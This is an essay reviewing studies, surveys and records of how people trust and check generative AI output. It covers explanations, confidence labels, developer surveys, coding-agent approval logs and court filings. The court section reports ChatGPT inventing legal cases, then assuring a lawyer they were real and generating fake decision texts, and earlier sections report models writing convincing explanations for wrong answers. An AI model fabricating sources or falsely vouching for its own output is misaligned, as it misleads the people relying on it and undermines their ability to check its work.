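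Real models fall somewhere between these two aids. *Improving LLM Generations via Fine-Grained Self-Endorsement* (2024) finds that a method that compares the contents of several sampled answers makes generated biographies more factual. Such a method can work only if a model's false statements vary more between samples than its true ones do. But most of GPT-4's answers to the puzzle about the elder brother named the same wrong woman, so asking again would usually have confirmed the mistake.

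Agreement is also poor evidence when the answers share a source of error. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested groups of three AI agents that debated a question until they reached a consensus. On one set of ethics questions, the groups were right 87.7% of the time. Accuracy fell to 71.9% when the researchers gave one agent a false fact, and to 55.3% when they gave it to all three. Because the researchers supplied the false fact, the result doesn't show how often models share errors on their own.

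### Showing several answers at once

Swoopes and colleagues tested whether seeing a model's answers vary changes how much people trust it. Their 19 participants, nearly all graduate students, each considered one question under three conditions: with a single answer from GPT-4, with ten answers, and with ten answers in which colours marked the similar passages. Participants' questionnaire responses showed no significant effect on trust, mental workload or how human the model seemed. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

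In interviews, participants drew opposite conclusions from variation in the model's answers. One who had the puzzle said that many different answers would suggest the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another, who had asked who invented the lightbulb, thought the varied answers made the model look knowledgeable. A third had seen the model repeatedly give the same main answer about whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, and said, "I wouldn't even check Google." Not checking did no harm here because the answer was right, but it would be risky with the puzzle.

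In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) ran a larger experiment with 252 people. They asked which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, and showed each person one, two or three generated passages. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom, and others named Germany. The researchers edited the passages to have the same structure and matching details, so that a wrong passage would not seem less detailed or worse written than a right one.

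People who saw passages that disagreed rated the AI as less capable, but they scored better on questions about what they had read. Both effects were greater with two passages than with three, possibly because three passages with two possible answers always leave a majority, which a reader can adopt without thinking further. Lee and colleagues estimated that, with a more accurate model, showing two passages would lower people's opinion of the AI less and improve their comprehension more.

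The experiment shows that people notice and respond to disagreement, at least for this one question, but not that they respond to randomness. Two passages that name different countries can't both be right, so everyone who saw a disagreement also saw an error. They may have rated the AI lower because it was wrong, and might have judged an encyclopedia with two contradictory entries the same way.

### An explanation for any answer

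In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each. ChatGPT's first answer was right 34 times and wrong 13 times. People rejected only one of the right answers and kept nine of the wrong ones. The researchers then suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong, and had people try the questions again. In 44 of 47 second attempts, people submitted the same answer as before.

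In the main experiment, 308 people answered eight questions with two possible answers each, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. A fictional model called Theta gave each person four right answers and four wrong ones. They received no feedback. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. The last column below shows people's accuracy averaged over Theta's right and wrong answers.

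| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People often agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. An explanation made people more likely to agree with Theta's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones.

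ChatGPT generated the explanations when the researchers asked it why the right answer to each question was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. Participants who saw no sources rated how well each response justified its answer on a seven-point scale. Responses with explanations averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. An expert system of the kind Dijkstra and colleagues studied can list the rules it applied, but a language model's explanation is further generated text in support of the answer, and may not describe how the model reached it.

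Explanations can still do more good than harm if the model is accurate enough. Suppose people behaved as they did in this experiment, but with a model that was right 90% of the time. With explanations alone they would be right in

0.9 × 78.2 + 0.1 × 17.2 = 72.1%

of cases, compared with 69.2% with sources alone and 62.7% with bare answers. Sources alone would do better than explanations alone only if the model was right less than about 75% of the time. An experiment that makes half the answers wrong gives more weight to a feature's effect on errors than everyday use would.

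### Links that few people open

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on any source links, and people opened at least one link in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Because people chose whether to click, some of this difference may reflect how careful they were.

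Links can also reassure people who don't open them. Some participants wrote that sources made an answer more credible, and others treated their absence as a warning. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, sources raised people's average confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, even though fewer people agreed with Theta.

The links in this experiment led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, even when the answer beside them was wrong, so a person who read the pages had a good chance of finding the error. But Kim and colleagues cite studies in which chatbots invented sources or cited pages that did not support their claims. Such links might make people rely more on wrong answers, but this experiment did not test that.

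Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

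Participants agreed with wrong answers that had no explanation about 73% of the time, so a contradiction in an explanation seems to have done little more than cancel the explanation's persuasive effect. This comparison is also less reliable than the others, because the contradictions arose by chance in three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### What the model's probabilities reveal

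A model's probabilities can show that an answer is doubtful even when the answer's wording does not. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues recorded the probabilities that a model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D in multiple-choice questions. They then showed people the question and the model's explanation of its answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. In their illustration of the method, the model gives C a probability of 46%, but a person who reads the explanation puts the chance that C is right at 95%.

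They use the term "calibration gap" for the difference between the model's confidence and people's confidence in it. They also measure a discrimination gap, which is how much better the model's probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones than people's estimates do. In Lee and See's terms, the first gap concerns the calibration of people's trust and the second its resolution.

A user could estimate these probabilities by asking the same question many times at a temperature of 1 and counting the answers. A developer could also read the probabilities directly and show them to her. If she sees only one confident paragraph in favour of C, she has neither the counts nor the probabilities.

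Steyvers and colleagues tested 301 people with answers from the language models GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. People tended to overestimate the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. People may treat length as a sign of knowledge because a person who knows little about a subject usually writes little about it, whereas a language model can produce a long explanation for a bad answer as easily as for a good one.

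The researchers then had the models begin their explanations with words that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When these words matched the model's probabilities, both gaps narrowed. This remedy works only if the probabilities are informative. If a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to a false answer, its explanation will express high confidence and give people even more reason to believe the answer.

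### Words and labels for doubt

The way a model words its doubt also affects whether people believe its answers. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested medical answers that began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...". People agreed with these answers less often and became more accurate overall, while impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects. Warren, Eser and colleagues reviewed this experiment in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) and concluded that people are highly sensitive to how a model phrases its uncertainty.

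A label can express confidence without changing the answer's wording. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. People first answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice labeled as high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The advice came from a simulated AI system that was right on 10 of the puzzles.

The researchers counted a confidence label as well calibrated if it was high on right advice or low on wrong advice, and as miscalibrated if the reverse. After people saw the advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with well-calibrated labels, but by only 2 points on puzzles with miscalibrated labels. People tended to accept wrong advice labeled high-confidence and to reject right advice labeled low-confidence.

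The same people saw both well-calibrated and miscalibrated labels from the same simulated system, so these figures don't compare a good system with a bad one. Eight labels were well calibrated, seven were miscalibrated and five were medium. A high or low label was therefore right in only 8 of 15 cases, little better than chance, yet people let the labels guide them. Without being told otherwise, they seem to have assumed that the labels were informative.

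The size of the difference is less certain. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so one group of puzzles may have been harder. Fregosi and colleagues also don't state how much of the advice in each group was correct. If the well-calibrated group contained more correct advice, accuracy would have risen more there even without labels.

Warren and colleagues tested indicators of accuracy on 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about gardening, physics or a medicine. Half the answers were wrong. One recommended watering a snake plant every day, and another multiplied a force by a mass when it should have divided. Some people saw no indicator, while others saw a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence.

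The indicators had small effects. People who saw a sign of high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those who saw a sign of low confidence rated it at 3.62. The averages for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. The researchers had assigned the confidence levels regardless of whether the answers were right, yet the levels affected ratings about as much as correctness did. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected trust. Trust fell by an average of 1.42 points if the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 if it was right.

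People only rated a screenshot and had nothing to decide, so the experiment can't show how indicators affect reliance. That may be why its effects were smaller than those Fregosi and colleagues found. People who rate a single answer also can't learn whether a chatbot's labels are reliable.

Eight interviews by the same team suggest that confidence scores may also not work as designers intend because people interpret them differently. Some people took "85% confident" to mean that the answer had an 85% chance of being right. Others took it to mean that 85% of the answer was accurate, or that the answer closely matched its source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". A person who reads the score this way will check less, even though a 15% chance of error could justify a check.

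### Voice, the word "I" and age

A chatbot writes much as a person does, so people may judge it as they would judge a person. MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* describes research by Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan on how people form beliefs about what a model can do. If a friend is fussy about other people's grammar, you might expect her to write good sentences too. The researchers argue that people generalise about language models in the same way. Such generalisations may be wrong, because a model's writing well about tax law is little evidence that it can add up a tax bill.

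*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested which human features matter by giving 1,530 American adults answers from a simulated language model. The answers appeared as text alone or as text with speech, and the model called itself either "I" or "the system". With speech, people found the model more human and rated its answers as more accurate. The word "I" had no consistent effect.

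A voice adds no information about whether an answer is true, so it can make trust less well calibrated. Both generative AI and conventional machines can speak. Satnavs give spoken directions, and a recorded voice repeated "stall" to the crew of Air France 447. If a voice makes a false answer more believable, designers of conventional machines face the same problem.

The absence of an effect for "I" is compatible with the 2024 experiment, in which first-person doubt had a stronger effect than impersonal doubt. Cohn and colleagues varied the pronoun throughout an answer, while the 2024 experiment varied how the answer expressed doubt. People may care who is unsure without caring which pronoun a machine uses in the rest of an answer.

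Adults aged 18 to 26 found the system less human, trusted it less and rated its answers as less accurate than older adults did, but they responded to the voice in much the same way as other generations. They were more likely to check answers about cooking, while people aged 58 to 78 were more likely to check answers about medicines and health disorders. People may check most when they have the most to lose, or when they know enough about the subject to doubt the answer. A single survey of different age groups can't separate the effects of being young from those of having grown up with chatbots.

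### Which differences from older tools are established

These experiments show that explanations, sources, length, confidence labels and a voice can change people's trust or reliance. They included no conventional aid for comparison, so they can't show that people trust generated answers differently from the output of older tools. Most of these features could accompany a conventional aid too. Fregosi and colleagues, for example, gave advice as a simulated answer with a label, which any diagnostic program could have displayed.

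Generative AI's readiness to explain any answer comes closest to making it different in kind from earlier machines. An altimeter that reads 200 feet too high gives no reasons for the reading, whereas ChatGPT wrote explanations for wrong answers that people found as good as those for right ones. But Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which explanations from more conventional AI systems also led people to accept wrong advice. It is plausible that generated explanations are more persuasive, because they are fluent and can address any question, but none of these experiments compared the two kinds of explanation.

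The effect of fluency is also more often assumed than measured. Steyvers and colleagues varied how long explanations were and how confident they sounded, but a short or hesitant explanation can still be fluent. To isolate fluency, an experimenter would have to give people the same claims in smooth and in clumsy prose.

None of these studies separates the effect of randomness from the effects of both fluency and error rate. Swoopes and colleagues showed people real variation between answers, but the answers also differed in errors and reasoning, and people had much more to read with ten answers than with one. Lee and colleagues controlled the wording, but could not show people a disagreement without also showing an error.

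A better test would compare the fixed aid with the random aid, giving both the same error rate and writing style and letting people ask each question as often as they liked. If people who asked only once trusted the two aids equally, but people who asked again did not, the variation they had seen would explain the difference. Another group could use the fixed aid but be led to believe that it was random, which would test whether that belief is enough to change trust. Without such a test, the claim that people trust chatbots differently because their output is random rests on argument, and its proponents have to explain how randomness could affect the many users who see only one answer.

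## Surveys and records of use: what people say and what they do

In experiments with planted errors, researchers know which answers are wrong, but they also choose the questions and the tool. Surveys and usage logs cover tools people use for their own work. They show how many people use AI, how many say they trust it, and sometimes how many say they check it. They rarely show whether the AI was right, so on their own they can't show that anyone trusted it too much.

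### More people use AI than trust it

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries, carried out between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The University of Melbourne ran the study with funding from the accounting firm KPMG. The researchers recruited about 1,000 people per country from online panels and matched them to the population by age, gender and region. They found that 66% used AI intentionally and regularly, while 54% were wary of trusting it. Regular use was higher in emerging economies than in advanced ones (80% compared with 58%), and so was trust (57% compared with 39%).

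Gillespie and colleagues asked about trust in AI systems in general, as well as in generative AI and AI used in healthcare and human resources, so their figures don't measure how accurate people think chatbots are. Respondents had more confidence in AI's technical ability than in its safety, security and ethical use, much as people in the 1970s polls trusted computers' calculations more than their owners' purposes. Someone can think ChatGPT writes good summaries and still not want an algorithm to screen her job application.

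In the same study, 66% of employees said they rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they make mistakes in their work because of AI, according to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*. The share of regular users is also 66%, but that is a separate measure. The figure for unevaluated output doesn't show how many answers go unchecked, since an employee may skip the check on nearly everything or only on trivial requests.

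The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has studied both attitudes and behaviour towards the AI summaries that appear above search results. In an August 2025 survey of about 5,000 American adults, 53% of those who had seen such summaries had at least some trust in them, but only 6% trusted them a lot. Pew had also analysed the web browsing of 900 adults in March 2025. When a search page had a summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits and on a source inside the summary in only 1%. When a page had no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

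Few people opened the pages where they could have checked a summary. Pew's browsing records don't show whether the summaries were accurate or whether checking them would have been worth the time. Someone looking up a shop's closing time may have no reason to read further. Searches that produce summaries may also differ from those that don't, so the summaries may not have caused the whole difference in clicks.

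In a 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 78.7% of respondents said it was important or very important for AI-generated code and technical answers to include their sources, according to @IT's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」 Stack Overflow調査が映す“定番回帰”とAIとの距離感*. But Pew's records and Kim and colleagues' experiment, in which most participants never clicked on a link, suggest that people who want sources don't necessarily open them.

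### Whether trust falls as use rises

Stack Overflow has asked programmers about AI every year since 2023, so its survey is one of the longest-running on generative AI. Its 2025 survey received 49,009 responses between 29 May and 23 June (ADTmag, *Stack Overflow Survey*, 2026). Tech.co's *Survey* gives most of the earlier figures for trust and favourable opinion.

| Year | Use or plan to use AI tools | Trust their accuracy | View them favourably |
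|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 70% | 42% | 77% |
| 2024 | 76% | 43% | 72% |
| 2025 | 84% | 33% | 60% |

Between 2023 and 2024, use rose by six points and trust hardly moved. The trend presented in Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), rising use and falling trust, fits the last year in the table. Active distrust grew from 31% in 2024 to 46% in 2025, according to The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025). Trust fell by only ten points, so the neutral group must also have shrunk, from 26% to 21%. ADTmag reports lower levels of trust but a similar drop, from 40% to 29%.

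Trust may have fallen because sceptics began to use AI, without anybody changing their mind. As a rough test, suppose the question about trust covered only people who used AI or planned to. Out of every 100 programmers in 2024, 76 were in that group, and 43% of them, or about 33, trusted AI. By 2025 the group had grown to 84. Even if none of the eight newcomers trusted AI, the share would have fallen only to 33 out of 84, or 39%. It actually fell to 33%, so newcomers alone can't explain the drop.

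Other changes in the sample might explain the decline in trust. Respondents volunteer, mostly through Stack Overflow's own site, blog and mailing list, and different people answer the survey each year. More than 65,000 took part in 2024. Programmers who take questions to a chatbot may visit the site less, which would leave a more sceptical group to answer the survey.

If trust did fall, it fell while the models were getting better at programming. Programmers may have trusted AI too much at first and then corrected this, or they may have begun giving it harder tasks, on which it fails more often. They may also have become too suspicious. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't measure how often the tools were right.

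The series can't simply be extended to 2026 because the question changed. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), developers used to be asked whether they used AI in their "development process", but in 2026 they ticked the kinds of AI tool they used at work. Libnanews' *Developers* reports 30,903 valid responses between 23 June and 5 August, of which 17,464 answered the question about use. Of these, 65.9% used coding assistants or agents. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* puts the share who use no AI tools at 17.2%.

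In the 2026 results, almost half of respondents said they trusted AI when they could easily verify its work, but only 6.6% would trust it with important decisions. A programmer who can easily test the AI's code has little to lose if it is wrong, so her willingness to use AI may reflect confidence in her test more than in the AI.

Gillespie and colleagues compared surveys over a longer period, with better samples. They surveyed 17 of the countries in their study in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, and again two years later. The share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while people's willingness to rely on AI fell in most of the countries. In Brazil, the share who felt worried about AI rose from about half to 75%. But people probably understood "AI" differently in the two surveys. Someone who was thinking of film recommendations in 2022 may have been thinking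 of a chatbot in 2024, so their answers could have changed even if their trust in each had not.

At any one time, people who use AI more tend to trust it more. People in emerging economies both use and trust AI more than people in advanced economies. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh. Those who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their trust in it at 3.43 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.85 for the others. Using AI may build trust, or people who trust it may use it more. In either case, average trust could still fall over time, since news of AI's errors and effects could lower everyone's trust at once.

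The 1970s polls did not ask people to compare themselves with computers. A survey by JetBrains, which sells programming tools, comes closer to doing so. IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* describes the results from 28,945 developers in 2026. Among those with one or two years' experience, 60% considered AI's solutions slightly or clearly better than their own, compared with 47% of those with at least 16 years. They may have meant that AI's solutions were shorter or quicker to write, not more accurate, and JetBrains has an interest in the popularity of such tools. But many programmers evidently rate AI's work above their own, even though distrust of its accuracy is common in their profession.

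### What people say about errors and checking

Surveys with fixed answers can't show what people mean by trust. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) asked 192 people mostly open questions in an online survey between December 2024 and January 2025. Nearly all the respondents were in Germany and Switzerland. Of the 187 who had used a language model, 68% said they had experienced a fabrication. Asked how fabrications had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight loss and 31% a significant loss.

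Some of that loss may have come from the survey itself. Ryser and colleagues showed participants an example of a fabrication, and one wrote afterwards that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". That participant had presumably received false answers before without noticing. The 18% who said they had never experienced a fabrication may have received none, or they may have failed to recognize them.

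Thirty-eight percent said they always verified the output, 51% sometimes did and 11% never did. A headline writer could describe the same people as careful, because 89% check at least some answers, or as careless, because 62% leave at least some unchecked. The 62% is close to the 66% of employees in Gillespie and colleagues' survey who rely on output without evaluating it.

One participant came close to stating the checking rule, saying they were more likely to verify an answer if an error would do more harm, if the answer seemed illogical, or if it lay outside their own knowledge. Others relied on intuition, and one wrote, "I follow my gut instinct". Intuition takes almost no effort, but it often misses fabrications that sound right.

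People also use the word "trust" in ways that researchers might not expect. "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%," wrote one participant, whose trust fell to 70–80% when the information had to be correct. Needing an answer for an essay doesn't make a model less accurate, so the participant seems to have meant willingness to use the answer, which depends on both the stakes and the expected accuracy. If a survey asks such a person for a single rating of trust, they will give one for whichever task comes to mind.

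A few participants believed that the machine had already checked the information. One explained, "I trust that the information was taken from valid Google sources". *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) analyses 58 students' accounts of fabrications. One student found it "quite astonishing for such a simple mistake to be done by an AI". This surprise fits the perfect automation schema, but other students blamed their own prompts or thought newer models fabricated less.

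Bouyzourn and Birch also interviewed four of their students. One, a postgraduate in biomedical AI, had begun to trust ChatGPT to gather information, but then he looked up its references and found that they did not exist. "I realised I can't trust it for more complex situations," he said, though he still trusted it with grammar. His trust gained functional specificity because he checked the references, and a student who never did so would have had no reason to distinguish between the two tasks.

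Hossain, Jahan and Shammo (2026), in *What Users Think of Generative AI*, analysed app-store reviews, written without a researcher's prompting. They collected 54,748 reviews of six apps, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and kept 17,012 that were in English and at least ten words long, the latest from May 2026. One program sorted the reviews by topic, and another classified their tone. Of the reviews about advertisements, 91% were negative, as were 89% of those about signing in and 83% of those about server failures.

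These percentages make the complaints seem more common than they were. Only 65 reviews were about advertisements, so 91% of them is about 59 reviews. Sign-in problems accounted for 566 reviews, or 3.3% of the total. The largest topic was general praise, and "accurate" was a frequent word in positive reviews. The length rule also removed many short reviews, which were disproportionately favourable.

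The analysis can't show how common distrust is. Hossain and colleagues read a sample of 300 reviews themselves and found that the program had correctly identified none of those they considered mainly about trust. People can write about trust without using the word, whereas almost everyone who can't sign in mentions an account or a phone number. Reviewers also can't complain about a false answer that they believed.

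### What users let a coding agent do

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands. By default, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, asks the user's permission before most steps that could change something. The user can approve each step or switch on automatic approval and let the agent continue alone. Every choice leaves a record, so researchers can study how closely people supervise the agent without having to ask them.

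In February 2026 Anthropic published measurements from these records. New users let the agent approve all its own steps in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, during about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.

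People did not interrupt less as they gained experience, as they should have if experience had only made them more trusting. Anthropic's explanation is that they shift from approving each step beforehand to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Operators of automated plants went through a similar change, from controlling the process to monitoring it, and Bainbridge doubted that people could monitor well for long.

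Part of the pattern has simpler explanations. A user who approves each step can simply refuse a bad one, but with automatic approval, the user has to interrupt the agent. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks. And people who dislike the agent will stop using it long before their 750th session, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start. The records don't show whether a user who let a turn finish was watching it.

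It is also unclear whether people who approve every step are checking carefully. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of the requests. Most requests may be harmless, which would make a high approval rate sensible, but people who answer the same question fifty times in an afternoon may also stop reading it. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how many of the approved steps were mistakes. Anthropic has that information for few sessions, if any, and it sells the agent whose use it is measuring.

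Delegation has become routine at some companies. Libnanews cites an August 2026 technical note in which Uber said it assigns more than 70% of its requests for code changes to agents, and that people still help validate the work. This too is a company's own account, and the percentage is of requests, which can be large or tiny.

He and colleagues, in a study from July 2026, followed 802 developers as their output doubled and found that code review came under strain. A simple example with invented numbers shows why this could matter even if nobody's trust changes. Suppose a team has ten hours a week to review 40 changes, or 15 minutes for each. One change in ten contains an error, and the reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so 0.8 errors a week get through. Now the team produces 80 changes in the same week. Each gets seven and a half minutes, and if the shorter review catches only 60% of errors,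 then

80 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 3.2

errors get through. Output has doubled, but undetected errors have quadrupled. An observer might call this growing overreliance on AI, though the reviewers may be as suspicious as ever and simply have less time.

In the JetBrains survey, 58% of developers said they had to spend more time reviewing AI-generated work, but 76% of regular users said AI had made their programming faster. People can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, timed 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks in early 2025, allowing AI on only some of them. The programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have changed too much since then for the experiment to show whether AI slows programmers now, but the result is a good reason to prefer records of work over people's estimates.

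### Invented cases in court

Court filings can provide proof that the output was false, which most surveys and logs lack. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over an injury from a serving cart. In March 2023 his lawyers filed a brief that cited several earlier decisions that Avianca's lawyers could not find. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had used ChatGPT for his research, and it had invented the cases.

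Schwartz had tried to check one of the cases by asking ChatGPT, which had invented it, whether it was real. ChatGPT answered that it was. A search of any legal database would have been an independent check. When the judge demanded copies of the decisions, the lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had also generated. In June 2023 the judge fined Schwartz, his firm and a colleague who had signed the brief a total of $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases after others questioned them.

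Schwartz told the court that he had thought ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own". If that is accurate, he relied on it too much because he trusted it too much. But he had an obvious reason to describe it that way, since an honest mistake is easier to excuse than carelessness.

The checking rule makes his error unusually clear. Suppose a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour and looking up a case takes two minutes, so the check costs $10. If the other side is sure to find an invented case and the fine is $5,000, the check is worth making whenever the chance that the case is invented exceeds 10/5,000, or one in 500. Damage to the lawyer's reputation would lower that threshold further. A lawyer would skip the check only if he thought fabrication was almost impossible or didn't think about it.

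Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which courts have dealt with material that generative AI invented. By spring 2026 it contained more than 1,000 cases, most of them from the United States. People representing themselves had filed more than half of the false material, and lawyers most of the rest. Usually an opposing lawyer or the judge looked up a citation and found nothing. Non-lawyers may have no subscription to a legal database and may not know how to search one, so checking a citation is harder for them than it would have been for Schwartz.

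The database shows that such errors continued long after *Mata* made headlines. It can't show how often they happen, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. A rising count doesn't necessarily mean that people using AI are more likely to make these errors. If ten times as many people used AI for their filings and each was half as likely to submit an invented case, the count would still rise fivefold. The count may also rise because judges and opponents have learned to look for the errors.

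Courts probably catch a larger share of these errors than most workplaces would, because the opposing side gains by finding them and it is easy to prove that a cited case does not exist. They are less likely to catch AI's misdescription of a real case, because someone has to read the decision to spot it. In an ordinary office, no opponent checks reports for errors, so an invented figure may never be found.

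### Why people rely on tools they distrust

The gap between use and trust can't be explained entirely by enthusiasts using AI and sceptics avoiding it. If 66% of people use AI regularly and 54% are wary of trusting it, the two groups add up to 120%, so at least 20% of people must be in both. The overlap could be as high as 54%. This means that between 30% and 82% of regular users are wary of trusting AI.

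Many of them may be behaving sensibly. Imagine a programmer who needs an hour to write a piece of code by hand. AI can draft it almost at once, and she needs 15 minutes to review the draft. She finds that 30% of the drafts are useless, in which case she writes the code herself. Her average time with AI is

15 + 0.3 × 60 = 33 minutes

which is a little over half of what she needed before. She could use AI every day, tell a survey that she distrusts its accuracy, and be right on both counts. Her reliance depends on her ability to recognise a bad draft, so she would lose the advantage if she stopped reviewing carefully or missed many of the errors.

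Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work. @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) reports that 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it (adding it to the shared project). The 96% would include a programmer who expects one error in a thousand, so the figure doesn't measure strong distrust. Most respondents used AI for prototypes (88%) and for services critical to their organisations (58%). The 52% who didn't always check may have skipped checks only on prototypes, but Sonar's figures don't show whether checking was more thorough for critical services.

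Checking takes time, so someone with a deadline tonight may skip a check that she would make in an ordinary week, even if her opinion of the AI has not changed.

Half the employees in Gillespie and colleagues' survey felt they would be left behind if they didn't use AI. This pressure doesn't always come from an employer. Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* quotes Marc Backes, a software engineer whose manager was not pushing him to use AI. "If I don't keep up, I will be left behind," he said, referring to the industry as a whole. People who use a tool for this reason are relying on it, but their reason has little to do with its accuracy.

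The tasks people have in mind when they report their trust also differ from those they bring to a chatbot. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* covers the 2025 Stack Overflow survey, in which 87% of respondents were concerned about the accuracy of AI agents and about three in four would still ask another person when they didn't trust an AI's answer. A programmer like this may ask a chatbot fifty easy questions and take one hard one to a colleague. A log would show heavy reliance on AI, while a survey might record her doubts about using it for the hard question.

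Some contradictions remain on closer inspection. Skitka's students had underestimated their aid and still obeyed it too often, and some of Ryser and colleagues' participants wrote both that they always verified ChatGPT's output and that they accepted its summaries without question. They may not have thought of a summary as something to verify. A summary would also be among the hardest things to check, because a person has to read the document she wanted to avoid reading to find out whether anything was left out.

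## How far the comparison with aviation holds

Microsoft sells its generative AI assistants under the name Copilot, and writers on AI often draw on aviation when discussing how far to trust such tools. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an article by Microsoft researchers in Communications of the ACM, draws on Bainbridge to warn of four problems that pilots encountered first: lapses in vigilance, sudden handovers of control to the human, loss of skill and automation bias. It recommends that an AI system act like a human copilot, supporting the pilot, who makes the critical decisions and is responsible for the flight.

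Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, make a similar case for medicine. Most of them work in eye hospitals or eye research, and three work in Lufthansa's flight safety department. They note that medicine has already borrowed surgical checklists and simulator training from aviation, and they want doctors to treat AI as a "digital copilot" instead of an autopilot. They also cite early evidence that doctors can lose skills as pilots do. When endoscopists who regularly used AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, worked without it, their detection rate was 6 percentage points lower than before they had the AI. The study compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them.

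In *AI in medicine vs. aviation*, Lazarus (2026) replies to a doctor whose plane had landed itself in fog and who wondered when AI would handle the hardest diagnoses the same way. Lazarus, also a physician, objects that an automatic landing has a fixed runway and predictable physics, whereas a patient and a doctor may not even agree on the goal. He also argues that responsibility is clear when a plane lands itself but unclear when an AI system misses a cancer. His first objection is strong, but the second overstates how clear responsibility is in aviation, since Boeing and Asiana disagreed about who was to blame for the crash in San Francisco.

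Lazarus ends by recommending a different role model from aviation, the pilot who knows when to trust her instruments and when to question them. The Microsoft researchers want much the same thing, as do Ong and colleagues. They all agree that a person should stay in charge, but this doesn't settle how much that person should trust the machine.

The word "copilot" can obscure that question. A human copilot has a licence, training on the aircraft and her own instruments, and calling an AI system a copilot doesn't give it any of these. According to the aviation magazine Airways, one principle in the FAA's roadmap for AI is to "avoid personification", because treating AI as a tool keeps it clear who is accountable.

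People who draw lessons from accidents can also oversimplify them. Air Facts (2023), a magazine for private pilots, blamed both 737 MAX crashes on pilots who ceded too much authority to automation, although the Lion Air crew had tried to counteract software they had never heard of. It also warned against taking the comparison too far, because generative AI differs fundamentally from deterministic programs. Determinism is only one reason pilots can trust flight automation. Regulators, engineers and airlines have also spent decades building arrangements that justify that trust, and most chatbot users have few of these.

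### Failure targets and software levels

Regulators of large airliners decide how often a system may fail by how bad the result would be.

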